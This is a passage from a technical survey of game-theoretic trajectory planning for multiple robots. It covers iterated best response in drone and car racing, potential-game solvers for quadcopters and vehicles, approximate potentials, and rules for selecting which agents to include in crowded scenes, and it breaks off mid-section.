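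The success of the companion solver, which uses a different correction, depends heavily on the starting guess. Zhang and Tsiotras let it try up to ten random guesses per merge and keep the first solution that passed the check. It found a valid solution in every game with two to seven cars, and in 98% of games with eight. If ten independent attempts all fail only 2% of the time, a single attempt must succeed at least about a third of the time on average. So valid equilibria are not rare in these games, but an eight-car planner may need several attempts to find one. It can run them in parallel, which uses more processor cores instead of more time.

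The planner for the race with six miniature cars used a small version of this idea, running two copies of Constrained Potential Surgery at once. One started from zero controls and the other from a simulated controller that followed the track and ignored the other cars. Zhang and Tsiotras avoided starting from the previous plan, although this is common with a single robot, because the solver could then keep producing plans that squeeze through a closing gap instead of finding a way around. Planning took 120 ms on average, and low-level controllers followed each plan at 100 updates per second. At the platform's top speed of 3.5 metres per second, a car covers 42 cm in 120 ms, more than two car lengths at 1:28 scale. However, the planner controlled every car, so it did not have to estimate what other drivers wanted, as a car on a real highway would.

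## Planning for one agent at a time: iterated best response in racing

Iterated best response improves one agent's plan at a time while keeping the other plans fixed. Each subproblem is then ordinary planning around moving obstacles, which avoids the large joint system of equations that Newton solvers need. Researchers have used the method to race drones and small cars, where a planner has to decide when to overtake and when to block.

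### One round

The procedure is short:

1. Guess a plan for every agent, such as carrying on at constant speed.
2. Find the best plan for agent 1 against the current plans of the others, and switch agent 1 to it.
3. Do the same for agents 2 to N, which completes one round.
4. Repeat until the plans stop changing or time runs out.

If a whole round changes none of the plans, they form a Nash equilibrium. In practice, the equilibrium is only local because the single-agent solver finds only a local optimum. Because each subproblem is an actual minimization, the method is less likely than an uncorrected Newton solver to stop at a saddle point.

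One round takes about as much work as N single-agent solves. The work in one step of a single-agent solver is proportional to T(n + m)³, while the work in a joint Newton step is proportional to T(Nn + Nm)³. With ten cars, one joint step therefore takes as much work as 100 rounds in which each car takes one step of its own. Each round also requires the distance from every car to every other, which for ten cars means 90 calculations per time step, but each one is simple.

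### How the cost comes back

The saving per round is useful only if the number of rounds stays small. A game with one number per agent shows how it can grow. Let agent i choose uᵢ to minimize

uᵢ²/2 + c uᵢ Σⱼ uⱼ − bᵢuᵢ, with j running over all agents except i

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best response uᵢ = bᵢ − c Σⱼ uⱼ. With c = 0.3, each agent does less when the others do more. If every bᵢ is 1, the equilibrium choice is 0.625 for three agents and 0.455 for five. Starting from zero, the choices develop as follows:

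| Round | 3 agents, all at once | 5 agents, all at once | 5 agents, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.24 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.40 to 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 1.24 | 0.42 to 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.54 | −0.49 | 0.44 to 0.46 |

Suppose every agent's choice is too high by the same amount e, and all agents update at once. Each agent responds to the N − 1 others by setting its own choice c(N − 1)e below the equilibrium. The error is multiplied by −0.6 in every round with three agents, and by −1.2 with five. Errors that add up to zero across agents shrink faster, because their size is multiplied by only |c| per round. Simultaneous updates therefore converge only if |c|(N − 1) is below 1.

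Updates made in turn avoid the overshoot because agent 2 sees agent 1's correction before making its own. This works because the game has a potential function, a single quantity that falls whenever one agent lowers its own cost. With c between 0 and 1, the potential has a single minimum, and every update in turn moves towards it. When all agents move at once, their combined moves can raise the potential, even though each move alone would lower it. With c = −0.3 and five agents, the agents reinforce one another so strongly that both kinds of update diverge. Most racing games have no exact potential function, so updates in turn can cycle without settling.

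Even when updating agents in turn converges, it takes more rounds as agents are added. In this example, shrinking the error by a factor of 1,000 takes about 6 rounds with five agents, 12 with ten and 30 with twenty. Since each round solves once for every agent, the totals are about 30, 120 and 600 single-agent solves, so four times as many agents need 20 times as many solves. The example is unusually hard because every agent affects every other equally, whereas cars on opposite sides of a track hardly interact. A joint Newton solver would need only one step here, because all the derivatives are linear.

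Slow convergence also explains why ALGAMES was 4 to 10 times faster in the comparison mentioned earlier, although each of its steps takes more work than a round of iterated best response. Le Cleac'h and colleagues used a game with linear dynamics, in which agents affected one another only through penalties for getting too close, and ALGAMES remained clearly faster with larger numbers of agents. However, both solvers had to reduce the remaining error below 10⁻⁴. A racing planner that replaces its plan several times a second can stop much earlier, and the comparison doesn't show which method gives the better plan after two or three rounds.

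### Adding a reason to block

In a two-drone race, each drone tries to finish the planning horizon as far ahead of the other as possible. Plain iterated best response optimizes the ego drone's plan while holding the opponent's plan fixed. The ego drone then can't change how far the opponent gets, so the opponent's progress doesn't affect the optimization and the ego drone has no reason to block it.

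Spica, Cristofalo and colleagues (2020), in *A Real-Time Game Theoretic Planner for Autonomous Two-Player Drone Racing*, put the incentive back. Their planner aims to maximize

sᵢ(uᵢ) − α sⱼ\*(uᵢ)

where sᵢ is the ego drone's progress along the track and sⱼ\* is the most progress the opponent can make once the ego drone has committed to plan uᵢ. The number α sets how aggressively the ego drone races.

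Computing sⱼ\* exactly would mean solving the opponent's problem again for every plan the ego drone considers. The planner instead uses a linear approximation, which it gets with almost no extra computation from the Lagrange multiplier on the opponent's collision constraint. That multiplier measures how much progress the opponent loses for every extra metre it has to keep clear. If it is 0.5, the opponent loses about 5 cm of progress when the ego drone moves 10 cm further into its way. With α = 1, the ego drone will give up as much as 5 cm of its own progress to make that move. When the drones are far apart, the multiplier is zero and the ego drone flies as fast as it can.

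This is sensitivity-enhanced iterated best response. The ego drone runs it alone, starting from the plans it computed a moment earlier and alternating between its own problem and its opponent's. It then solves its own problem once more so that its plan satisfies the constraints against the latest prediction. Spica, Falanga and colleagues (2018), in an earlier paper with the same title, make the maximum number of rounds adjustable. The method is close to ordinary planning against a fixed forecast when there are very few rounds, and approaches a full game solution as the number increases.

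Spica and colleagues prove that if the rounds converge and α is small enough, the result satisfies the first-order conditions for a Nash equilibrium of the original race. A large α can make one of the implied multipliers negative. The extra term affects which equilibrium the planner reaches, and is meant to favour the ego drone. They do not prove that the rounds converge, but the rounds did converge in their experiments.

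### Two drones on a track

In simulation, the faster drone always started behind the slower one. The sensitivity-enhanced planner flew against a planner that expected its opponent to continue straight ahead at full speed, and against plain iterated best response:

| Opponent | Wins with the faster drone, from behind | Wins with the slower drone, from in front |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line forecast | about 30% | about 80% |
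| Plain iterated best response | over 70% | about 60% |

As in the RD3G races, two win rates that add up to more than 100% indicate an advantage. The sensitivity term gave a clear advantage over plain iterated best response, but a much smaller one over the cruder forecast. Spica and colleagues explain that their planner overestimates an opponent that uses the cruder forecast. It expects the other drone to block, so it weaves sideways when it could fly straight past.

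They then raced two real quadrotors around an indoor oval about 10 metres long and 6 metres wide, with top speeds of 0.6 and 0.5 metres per second. Each drone used its own camera to track a coloured ball mounted on its opponent, while a motion-capture system supplied its own position and a laptop did the planning. The planner's prediction of the opponent's path helped keep the camera pointed at the opponent. Starting from behind, the drone using the game-theoretic planner overtook the one using the straight-line planner half the time, and the drone using the straight-line planner never overtook the other. When both drones used the game-theoretic planner, there was one overtake in 19 runs. The whole control system ran at 15 updates a second. Without onboard vision, the planner worked at speeds of up to 1.25 metres per second.

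These results are good, but two agents are too few to test how the method scales. *Game Theoretic Motion Planning for Multi-robot Racing* (Wang, Spica and Schwager, 2020) extended it to drones or cars with several opponents. *Multi-agent sensitivity enhanced iterative best response* (Wang, Taubner and Schwager, 2020) developed a multi-drone version for three-dimensional courses.

### Sampled responses for up to ten cars

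Computing each best response with an optimizer is often the slowest part of a round, especially when cars are close together. *SGTP* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the optimizer with sampling. For each car, a graphics card generates 128 random variations on the current controls and simulates them 1.2 seconds ahead. The planner discards any trajectory that leaves the track or comes too close to another car's predicted path, then picks the remaining one with the best score. It runs two rounds and then updates the ego car's trajectory once more.

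In simulated three-car races, the sampling version of iterated best response took 95 ms to plan on average and never more than 102 ms. The version with a conventional optimizer averaged 1.9 seconds and sometimes took over 4 seconds. Only the sampling version ran on a graphics card, so the 20-fold difference reflects hardware as well as the algorithm. Li and colleagues also raced between 2 and 10 cars on one track. The sampling version's computing time stayed low and nearly constant as cars were added, and there were no collisions, while the optimizer version's computing time rose rapidly.

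The number of simulations suggests why. Two rounds plus the final update need 896 simulated trajectories for three cars and 2,688 for ten. Comparing each trajectory with the other cars at 12 time steps takes about 22,000 distance calculations for three cars and 290,000 for ten. That is about 13 times as much work, but a graphics card does most of it in parallel.

The planner is fast, but it does not guarantee an equilibrium. All cars update simultaneously, each responding to the others' plans from the previous round, and this kind of update diverged with five agents in the example. Stopping after two rounds limits how far the plans can diverge, but they may still be far from an equilibrium. Blocking comes from a hand-tuned reward for lining up in front of a following car, whereas in the drone planner it results from the opponent's collision constraint.

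The planner won 95% of the 42 three-car races, all without a collision. Its opponents were copies of itself with reference speeds 10% lower, which makes the win rate less impressive. The rival planners also mostly raced copies of themselves, so the win rates don't show which would win head to head. The collision figures are more informative. The version with the optimizer won 86% of its races, but only 6% of those wins were free of collisions.

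### Better responses on a growing graph

Convergence is easier to prove when each agent's cost depends only on its own path and the agents interact only through collision avoidance. *Game theoretic controller synthesis for multi-robot motion planning Part I* (Zhu, Otte and colleagues, 2014) uses this structure in a planner that the robots run jointly. In every iteration, each robot adds one random sample to its graph of feasible motions. The robots then take turns searching their own graphs for a cheaper path that avoids the other robots' current paths, and they announce any change.

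A robot's old path remains available because its graph only grows and the other robots have to keep clear of the path it announced. The cost of its path can therefore never rise, and since costs can't fall below zero, they converge. Zhu and colleagues prove that the paths the process settles on form a Nash equilibrium. The algorithm is also *anytime*, meaning that once it has a solution, it can stop whenever a robot needs a plan and otherwise keeps improving the solution.

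In the worst case, the number of path checks per iteration grows linearly with the number of robots. If each of eight robots has 1,000 candidate paths, they check at most 8,000 paths per iteration, while a central planner that compares every combination of paths would have to consider 10²⁴. The linear count treats checking one path against all the other robots as one operation, and it doesn't bound the number of iterations.

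An equilibrium of this kind can also be a poor outcome. In 20 simulated trials with six robots at an intersection, Zhu and colleagues' equilibrium-seeking algorithm got 68% of the robots to their goals. A simpler method, which plans for the robots in a fixed order of priority and keeps improving the paths, got 93% of them there. Once some robots have planned their paths through the intersection, another may have no path through, and no robot can fix that by changing only its own plan. Zhu and colleagues show that the best possible outcome for the group is always an equilibrium, but their algorithm may settle on a worse one. It does spread the burden of giving way more evenly. Under fixed priorities without later improvement, the last robot in the order reached its goal in only 4 trials.

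### Nested search

A planner can also use best responses to test joint paths. Engle and colleagues first build a graph for each robot, whose edges are feasible one-second motions. An outer search then extends joint paths for all the robots, starting with the most promising. For each extension, an inner search takes one robot at a time, fixes the others' paths, and looks for a lower-cost path to the same final state in the same number of steps. If any robot has one, the algorithm discards the joint path.

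It can also discard every longer path that begins with that one. Suppose there is a lower-cost route to the position a robot reaches after five steps. The robot could take that route and then continue as before, so any longer plan that starts with the original five steps also fails to be an equilibrium. This argument requires costs that add up over time.

Engle and colleagues prove that the search returns the best equilibrium on the graph according to a global cost that the designer chooses. At a crossroads, changing the weights in that cost changes which car goes first. Iterated best response offers no such control, because its result depends on the starting guess and the order of updates. The guarantee covers only motions on the graph, and the inner search checks fewer alternatives than the usual definition of a Nash equilibrium requires. It considers only paths with the same end point,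 so a plan can count as an equilibrium even if a racing car could do better by ending up somewhere else.

The outer search also brings back exponential growth. On the racetrack map, each robot has about six possible motions per step, which gives roughly 40 joint extensions for two robots and 250 for three, and each extension may need an inner search for every robot. Adding a third robot raised the solve time from 0.1 to 60 seconds for one goal distance, and from 0.25 to 526 seconds for another. Solve times grew much more slowly on a crossroads map where the robots had few options. An earlier method by LaValle and Hutchinson, which keeps every candidate equilibrium instead of pruning, was 100 to 1,000 times slower on dense maps. But nested search is still far too slow for three racing cars to replan during the race.

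## Replacing many objectives with one: potential games for quadcopters

Taking turns worked in the five-agent example above because that game has a potential function, a single quantity whose change equals the change in an agent's cost whenever that agent alone switches plans. If this function can be written down, a planner can skip the turns and use ordinary single-robot control methods to minimize it over all agents' plans at once. The minimum is a Nash equilibrium. In *Potential iLQR*, Kavuncu, Yaraneri and Mehr (2021) showed that collision avoidance often leads to a game of this kind, and used the idea to fly two small quadcopters past each other.

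### The theorem and its proof

The theorem has three conditions. First, each agent's motion depends only on its own controls. Second, each agent's cost consists of a private term and one coupling term for every other agent, as in the trajectory games above. Third, any two agents penalize closeness to each other equally (cᵢⱼ = cⱼᵢ), though the penalty can differ from pair to pair.

Write Pᵢ for agent i's private cost over the whole horizon and Cᵢⱼ for the coupling cost between agents i and j. The potential function adds up all the private costs and counts each pair once:

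Φ = Σᵢ Pᵢ + Σ Cᵢⱼ, with the second sum over pairs i < j

Any open-loop plans that minimize Φ are an open-loop Nash equilibrium. For three agents, the proof takes three lines:

J₁ = P₁ + C₁₂ + C₁₃

Φ = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + C₁₂ + C₁₃ + C₂₃

Φ − J₁ = P₂ + P₃ + C₂₃

The remainder in the last line involves only agents 2 and 3. If only agent 1 changes its plan, the trajectories of agents 2 and 3 stay the same, and so does the remainder. Φ and J₁ therefore change by the same amount. At the minimum of Φ, agent 1 can't lower its own cost, because the same change would also lower Φ. The argument for agent 2 is the same, except that its cost contains C₂₁ where Φ contains C₁₂, so this step needs the symmetry C₁₂ = C₂₁. With more agents, the remainder has more terms, but none of them involves the deviating agent.

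The proof works only for open-loop strategies. If agent 2 followed a feedback rule, it would react when agent 1 moved, and the remainder would change.

Minimizing Φ is different from minimizing the sum of all costs, because the sum counts every coupling cost twice. In the earlier example of two cars with a gap one metre too short, each car's cost is the square of the remaining error plus the square of its own correction. Minimizing Φ has each car correct about 33 cm, which is the equilibrium. Minimizing the sum has each correct 40 cm, which lowers each car's cost from 0.22 to 0.20. This isn't an equilibrium, because either car could lower its own cost to 0.18 by correcting only 30 cm while the other still corrects 40 cm.

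### Which equilibria the planner finds

Kavuncu and colleagues note that minimizing Φ finds only some of a game's equilibria. Suppose two cars reach a merge, and waiting costs the first car 3 and the second car 1. If both go, they collide, at a cost of 10 each. The game has two equilibria without randomization, one for each order. Φ is 3 if the first car waits and 1 if the second car waits, so a planner that finds the global minimum always has the second car wait. The drivers may settle on the other order, which is also an equilibrium.

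In practice, the solver finds only a local minimum of Φ, which is a local equilibrium, so the starting guess can still determine which quadcopter goes first. *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation* (2026) combines the potential function with a search over ways around the other agents.

If no cost is negative, the plans that minimize Φ give the group a total cost at most twice the lowest possible. For any set of plans, the total of all agents' costs lies between Φ and 2Φ, because the total counts each coupling cost twice and Φ counts it once. The total for the minimizing plans is therefore at most twice the smallest value of Φ, and no plans can have a total below that value. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this bound for vehicles with symmetric interactions in *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles*. In the gap example, the actual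 ratio is only 1.11.

### What one problem saves

Kavuncu and colleagues minimize Φ with the iterative linear-quadratic regulator, the single-robot method that Fridovich-Keil and colleagues extended to games. The steps are the same as in the game version, but with one cost function instead of N.

The solver therefore stores one value matrix instead of one per agent. The matrix still has Nn rows and columns because it covers every agent's state, so updating it takes about (Nn)³ multiplications, compared with N(Nn)³ for the feedback game solver. This reduces the work by a factor of N, but the work still grows cubically with N. For the standard cars, the number of multiplications per time step falls from 5,184 to 1,728 with three cars, and from 640,000 to 64,000 with ten.

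Kavuncu and colleagues give their solver's computational complexity as O(n³), where n is the size of the joint state. The joint state includes every agent's state, so n grows as agents are added. For N agents that each have a state of size m, n is Nm and the complexity is O(N³m³).

A single objective Φ should also fall at every step, so the solver can reject any step that raises it, a check that most games don't allow because they have no such quantity.

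In simulation, Kavuncu and colleagues sent three agents with car-like dynamics through an intersection from 1,000 random starting conditions, with a five-second horizon. Their solver took 14 ms on average (standard deviation 8 ms), while the feedback game solver took 89 ms (standard deviation 50 ms). The count above suggests that their solver needs about a third of the computation per iteration for three agents, so the rest of the sixfold difference probably comes from needing fewer iterations or from the implementation. The solvers' outputs also differ, since the feedback solver returns rules for reacting to the other agents and theirs returns fixed control sequences.

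The hardware test used two Crazyflie quadcopters, and a motion-capture system tracked their positions. In one scenario, they started about 1.8 metres apart at roughly the same height and had to swap places. In the other, each also had to climb a metre. The planner looked one second ahead in steps of 0.2 seconds and sent new waypoints 20 times a second. The quadcopters flew normally until they came within the distance at which the collision penalty begins, then changed altitude to pass each other. One program planned for both, so neither had to infer the other's objective.

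### Hard constraints and more aircraft

The same idea works with hard constraints. *Efficient Constrained Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization using Dynamic Potential Games* (Bhatt, Jia and Mehr, 2022) minimizes a potential function Φ subject to shared constraints and obtains a generalized Nash equilibrium. If one agent changes its plan alone and the constraints still hold, the new plans are also feasible for the joint problem, so they cannot have a lower Φ, and the agent cannot have improved its own objective. With four agents moving on a plane, the method was on average 20 times faster than the state of the art. The joint problem has one Lagrange multiplier for each shared constraint, so its solution is an equilibrium in which the agents' multipliers for that constraint are equal, the same kind that ALGAMES computes.

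Larger groups still take much longer. *Strategically Robust Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization* (Qin, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) solved potential games for aircraft with very simple dynamics and 20 time steps. The median time was 0.045 seconds for two aircraft flying head-on, 0.095 seconds for four crossing a region, and 1.356 seconds for eight swapping places across a circle. Going from four to eight aircraft multiplied the time by about 14, compared with 8 under cubic growth. These times don't establish a growth law, because the eight-aircraft scene is also more congested and the paper used a general-purpose optimizer, which doesn't exploit the problem's structure as a specialized one would. But eight agents can be too many for a 100 ms deadline even when the game has a potential function.

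Qin and colleagues mainly addressed a different weakness, which is that an open-loop equilibrium assumes every aircraft follows its plan exactly. They let each aircraft plan against an imaginary adversary that can shift the other aircraft's controls by a limited amount to bring them as close to it as possible at each time step. If all aircraft have the same linear dynamics and the adversary has the same limit for each, the new game still has a potential function. Solving it took 1.4 to 2 times as long as solving the original, and the ratio didn't grow with the number of aircraft. Planning against the adversary kept the aircraft well clear of each other when they flew head-on but hardly changed their courses when they flew in parallel. Raising the collision penalty instead pushed them apart by similar amounts in both cases.

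### Splitting the problem among neighbours

Two quadcopters at opposite ends of a room don't need to be in the same optimization problem. Williams, Chen and Mehr (2023), in *Distributed Potential iLQR*, use this to break the joint problem into smaller ones. At every replanning step:

1. The planner takes the trajectories that it predicted in the previous step and links any two agents that come within a chosen distance of each other at some point in the horizon.
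2. Each agent builds a local potential function from its own private cost, its neighbours' private costs and the coupling costs with those neighbours.
3. Each agent minimizes its local function with the same solver as before.
4. It keeps its own controls, discards the ones it computed for its neighbours, and communicates its plan to the others.

If each agent and its neighbours form a group of size k, solving all N local problems takes work proportional to N × k³, compared with N³ for the joint problem. The local problems take less total work only if k is smaller than N^(2/3), which is about 4.6 for ten agents. But the agents can solve their problems in parallel, in which case planning time depends only on k³.

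| Agents | Group size | Joint problem (N³) | All local problems (N × k³) | One local problem (k³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1,000 | 270 | 27 |
| 10 | 6 | 1,000 | 2,160 | 216 |
| 30 | 4 | 27,000 | 1,920 | 64 |
| 30 | 30 | 27,000 | 810,000 | 27,000 |

The last row shows a crowd in which all the agents are close to each other. Each agent then solves the full problem, so splitting saves no time. In Williams and colleagues' example graph of five agents, the groups have 3, 4, 3, 3 and 2 members. The total work is 153, more than the 125 for the joint problem, but the largest local problem takes only 64. So the method is best suited to many agents spread over a large area.

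The method is approximate because the agents no longer solve the same problem. In the five-agent graph, agent 1's neighbours are agents 2 and 3, but agent 2 also has agent 4 nearby, so agent 1 may expect agent 2 to move aside in a direction that agent 4 is blocking. The local potential functions that Williams and colleagues give for navigation also omit the coupling costs between an agent's neighbours, so agent 1 may predict that agents 2 and 3 will fly through each other. Sharing plans and replanning frequently can correct such errors, but Williams and colleagues leave open how the local problems interact in theory, and their method does not guarantee that the combined plans are an equilibrium.

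They compared it with the joint solver in simulations with three kinds of dynamics, including a six-state quadcopter, using 30 random starting conditions and a horizon of 40 steps of 0.1 seconds each. Without a time limit, the local problems were consistently faster to solve. The advantage grew with the number of agents and was largest for the simplest dynamics. Solve times still rose for both methods as the scene became more crowded, as we'd expect if agents had more neighbours.

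Both solvers also ran with a deadline, using whatever plan was ready when time ran out. With few agents, the two did about equally well. Beyond six agents, the joint solver's results varied much more, with some agents ending far from their goals, while the distributed solver stayed more consistent and did better in most cases. This is the more useful comparison for a real robot, which has to act on the plan it has at the deadline.

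In the hardware test, five quadcopters flew past each other at two separate crossing points. An eight-core laptop ran the planner and sent the commands in near real time. Williams and colleagues report that the quadcopters behaved more smoothly than with the joint solver, but that their trajectories were sensitive to the choice of cost weights. The 2021 test used fewer aircraft, though the simulations suggest that the joint solver would also have handled five.

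### A cautious car and an aggressive one

The symmetry condition looks unrealistic for traffic, where some drivers worry much more about close passes than others. We can test it by changing the gap example so that the cautious car weighs the remaining error four times as heavily as the aggressive car does. With r for the remaining error and a and b for the two corrections, the costs are

cautious: 4r² + a², aggressive: r² + b², where r = 1 − a − b

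In equilibrium, the cautious car corrects 67 cm, the aggressive car corrects 17 cm, and the gap stays 17 cm too short. If a planner instead gives both cars the average weight of 2.5, it predicts that each will correct 42 cm. But if the cautious car follows this plan, the aggressive car's best response is to correct only 29 cm, which leaves the gap 29 cm too short.

The planner can avoid this error by dividing all of the cautious car's costs by 4, which doesn't change what the car prefers. Its cost becomes r² + a²/4, so both cars now have the same coupling cost, and the potential function is r² + a²/4 + b². The minimum is at a = 67 cm and b = 17 cm, which is the exact equilibrium. Such a rescaling exists for any two cars with the same penalty function and any positive weights.

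Kavuncu and colleagues left open whether games with unequal penalties have a potential function. *Strategic Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Domains* (2023) uses *weighted* potential games to handle such cases, and in its simulation the agent with the highest collision weight yields the most. Hu and colleagues work out exactly when rescaling succeeds for agents with a common penalty function. If wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i puts on being close to agent j, then three mutually interacting cars must satisfy

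w₁₂ × w₂₃ × w₃₁ = w₂₁ × w₃₂ × w₁₃

and the same must hold around every larger loop of agents. The condition holds if each driver is equally cautious towards everyone, and also if each weight is the driver's caution multiplied by the size of the other vehicle. But it fails for three cars on a roundabout if each driver pays twice as much attention to the car ahead as to the car behind, because one product is then 8 and the other is 1.

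Rescaling also fails if one driver ignores another completely, for example by looking at a phone while others try to avoid the car, because no multiple of zero equals a positive weight. It fails when penalties have different shapes. If one driver's penalty starts at three metres and another's at one metre, the two aren't proportional. Rescaling fails in a pursuit as well, because one agent wants to be close and the other far away, so their coupling costs have opposite signs.

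A designer can often express differences between drivers through private costs and keep the collision penalty symmetric. Hu and colleagues simulated eight vehicles at an intersection without traffic lights. They set the penalty for departing from the target speed 30 times as high for vehicles on the major road as for those on the minor road, and the game still had an exact potential function. The vehicles on the major road kept close to their target speeds, and the trailing vehicles on the minor road slowed down to let them pass.

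### When no exact potential exists

If no rescaling makes the game symmetric, a planner can use a function that almost has the right property. In an α-potential game, when any one agent switches plans, the change in its cost differs from the change in Φ by at most α:

|ΔJᵢ − ΔΦ| ≤ α

At the minimum of Φ, no deviation lowers Φ, so no agent can lower its own objective by more than α by deviating. This is called an α-Nash equilibrium. If a solver only gets Φ to within ε of its minimum, the bound becomes α + ε. *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) uses this result for games with random noise.

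For vehicles, Hu and colleagues construct Φ by giving each pair the average of its two weights. If K is the largest size of the closeness penalty per time step, then

α ≤ T × K × maxᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ − wⱼᵢ|

The bound is zero when the weights are symmetric, and it grows with the horizon and with the asymmetry. It can be too loose to help. For the cautious and aggressive cars, with weights 4 and 1, K = 1 and T = 20, the bound is 60, while overlapping for the entire horizon would add only 80 to the cautious car's cost. Each additional aggressive car near the cautious one adds another 60 to the bound. Rescaling the two cars' costs reduces the bound to zero, so rescaling is worth trying before accepting an approximation.

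Hu and colleagues find the best scaling factors by repeatedly halving an interval and solving a linear program each time. The program has about one variable for each agent and each interacting pair, so the time this step takes grows polynomially with the number of agents.

Hu and colleagues tested the rescaling on nine simulated vehicles, three each of large, medium and small size, moving along a line from the same starting point to the same target. Small vehicles gave large ones a high weight, while large vehicles gave small ones a low weight. For one such pair, the weights were about 18 and 0.06. Averaging gives both a weight of about 9, so the large vehicle makes far too much room. Hu and colleagues also added small random changes to the weights, so that no rescaling could make the game exactly symmetric. Without rescaling, one large vehicle could have cut its cost by 64.7% by deviating,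 and another by 49.9%. With rescaling, no vehicle could have cut its cost by more than 4%.

This is a large improvement, and checking deviations directly is much more informative than the bound. But these vehicles are points on a line, and each follows a rule that depends only on the time and its own state, so it doesn't react when another vehicle does something unexpected. Hu and colleagues also trained rules for 30 vehicles. Φ fell steadily during training and the trajectories looked orderly, but Hu and colleagues report the deviation test only for nine vehicles.

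### Asymmetry in crowds and networks

*Distributed Games with Jumps* (Guo, Li and Zhang, 2025) studies how α changes as the number of people, N, grows. In its model, each person's total concern about others is divided by N − 1, so each individual matters less as N grows. With symmetric weights, α is zero for any N. With asymmetric weights, the result depends on a graph that connects each person to at most a fixed number of others. If the asymmetry between two people halves with each additional link between them, and each person has at most four links, the bound on α falls in proportion to 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of people halves the bound on the error. If the asymmetry fades more slowly, as a power of the number of links, α shrinks only about as fast as a power of 1/log N.

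So the approximation can improve as the crowd grows. This assumes that each individual matters less as others are added, which is reasonable for general crowding but not for collisions, where a single neighbour matters just as much in a crowd of a thousand. The numerical tests by Guo and colleagues use four players and symmetric weights within each scenario, so they show how the method works but don't test how α shrinks.

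An approximate potential can also stop iterated best response from cycling. In *Asymmetric Network Games*, Rokade, Jain and colleagues (2025) let an agent switch only if it gains more than α + ε. Every such switch improves Φ by at least ε, so if the absolute value of Φ never exceeds M, the process ends after at most 2M/ε switches. At that point, no agent can gain more than α + ε by switching. Agents can instead all move at once in small steps, but the guarantee weakens to 2α.

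Rokade and colleagues describe four friends who influence one another almost equally, with weights between 0.90 and 0.99. Here α is 0.33 and the largest possible payoff is 3.30, so under the guarantee an agent could miss out on up to a tenth of that payoff. Adding one very influential person raises the largest payoff to 12.48 but α only to 0.35, because the influence is nearly mutual. Standard convergence conditions fail for both networks because the interactions are too strong. But each agent in these games chooses a single number once, which is much simpler than choosing a trajectory.

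### Splines: fewer numbers per agent

The methods so far reduce the number of objectives or agents in each problem. A planner can also describe each trajectory with fewer numbers. In *Potential Games on Cubic Splines for Multi-Agent Motion Planning of Autonomous Agents* (Williams and Deshmukh, 2024), each agent chooses a few waypoints, equally spaced in time, and connects them with a cubic spline, a smooth curve whose acceleration has no jumps.

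All agents then adjust their waypoints at the same time, each taking a small step that lowers its own cost. Simultaneous best responses overshot in the earlier five-agent example, but small steps avoid this when the game has a potential function. Each agent's cost has the same slope as Φ with respect to that agent's waypoints, so if all agents use the same step size, their combined step is a gradient descent step on Φ.

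Williams and Deshmukh planned 400-second flights for three electric aircraft, using six spline segments for each, and found a solution in less than two seconds. Six segments have seven waypoints in three dimensions, so the planner chooses 21 numbers per aircraft, compared with 1,200 if it chose three controls every second. Having fewer numbers to choose makes long horizons practical, but it doesn't change how the problem grows with N, since the planner still has to compare every pair of aircraft at many points along their curves.

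Each segment in this example lasts 67 seconds, so the curve is too coarse for a sudden evasive manoeuvre. The method also penalizes high speed and acceleration without strictly limiting them, and it relies on a separate controller to follow the curve. It is therefore much better suited to planning aircraft routes than to planning how two quadcopters swap places in a small room.

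## Leaving agents out: player selection in crowds

A robot crossing a crowded hall only needs to plan around people who might affect its path. It can build a smaller game with itself and a few selected agents, solve it with any of the solvers above, apply the first control, and then select again. When the work grows with the cube of the number of players, going from 10 players to 3 cuts it about 37-fold. The distributed method for quadcopters also solves smaller problems, but its agents share their plans, which strangers in a hall don't do.

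Qiu and colleagues call the smaller problem a masked game. For every other agent j, the mask of ego agent i contains a number mᵢⱼ, which is 1 if agent j is in the game and 0 if not. The planner deletes the states, dynamics and costs of every agent with a 0. The ego agent's planned path can then go straight through a deleted agent, so safety depends on choosing the right agents and repeating the selection soon.

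### Rules for choosing

The two simplest rules use distance. A threshold rule keeps every agent within a fixed radius, so it adapts to the density of the crowd but doesn't limit the size of the game. A nearest-neighbour rule keeps the k closest agents, which limits the size but may include irrelevant agents when the crowd is sparse and leave out important ones when it is dense.

The agents' top speed sets a lower limit on the radius. In *Game-Theoretic Safe Multi-Agent Motion Planning with Reachability Analysis*, Mai, Liwang and colleagues (2025) make the radius at least twice the top speed times the length of a time step, so that no agent outside it can arrive before the next update. For cars with a top speed of 15 metres per second and steps of 0.1 seconds, that is 3 metres. Two cars driving at each other would have no room to brake at that distance, so a planner that looked only at current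 positions would need a much larger radius. Mai and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing neighbours based on predicted trajectories. To guarantee that no agent outside the radius could arrive within a five-second horizon, the radius would have to be 150 metres.

Distance also doesn't show which way an agent is moving. Chahine and colleagues compared the nearest-neighbour rule with five other rules. Each rule gives every other agent a score, and the ego agent keeps the p agents that rank highest. In the table, h is the squared distance between two agents minus the square of a safety radius R, and each dot stands for a rate of change over time.

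| Rule | What it ranks by | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Smallest distance | Positions |
| Jacobian | How much the ego agent's collision cost changes with the other agent's controls | Positions, velocities, controls, dynamics |
| Hessian | How much that sensitivity changes with the ego agent's own controls | The same |
| Cost evolution | Largest rise in 1/distance² over the last time step | Positions |
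| Barrier function | Smallest ḣ + κh | Positions, velocities |
| Control barrier function | Smallest ḧ + 2κḣ + κ²h | Positions, velocities, controls, dynamics |

Suppose R is 1 metre and κ is 5, the value Chahine and colleagues used. Drone A is 2 metres from the ego drone and keeps pace with it, while drone B is 3 metres away and heading straight for it at a steady speed. The nearest-neighbour rule always picks A. The barrier function picks B if B is closing at more than 4.2 metres per second. The control barrier function gives more weight to the closing speed, so it picks B above 2.3 metres per second.

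### Tests with 9, 25 and 27 agents

Chahine and colleagues tested the rules on simulated agents that start on a grid and move to randomly chosen grid positions. Every agent planned with ALGAMES. In each setting, all agents used the same rule and considered the same number of others, from one to four. For each setting, they averaged the smallest distance between any two agents over 20 runs.

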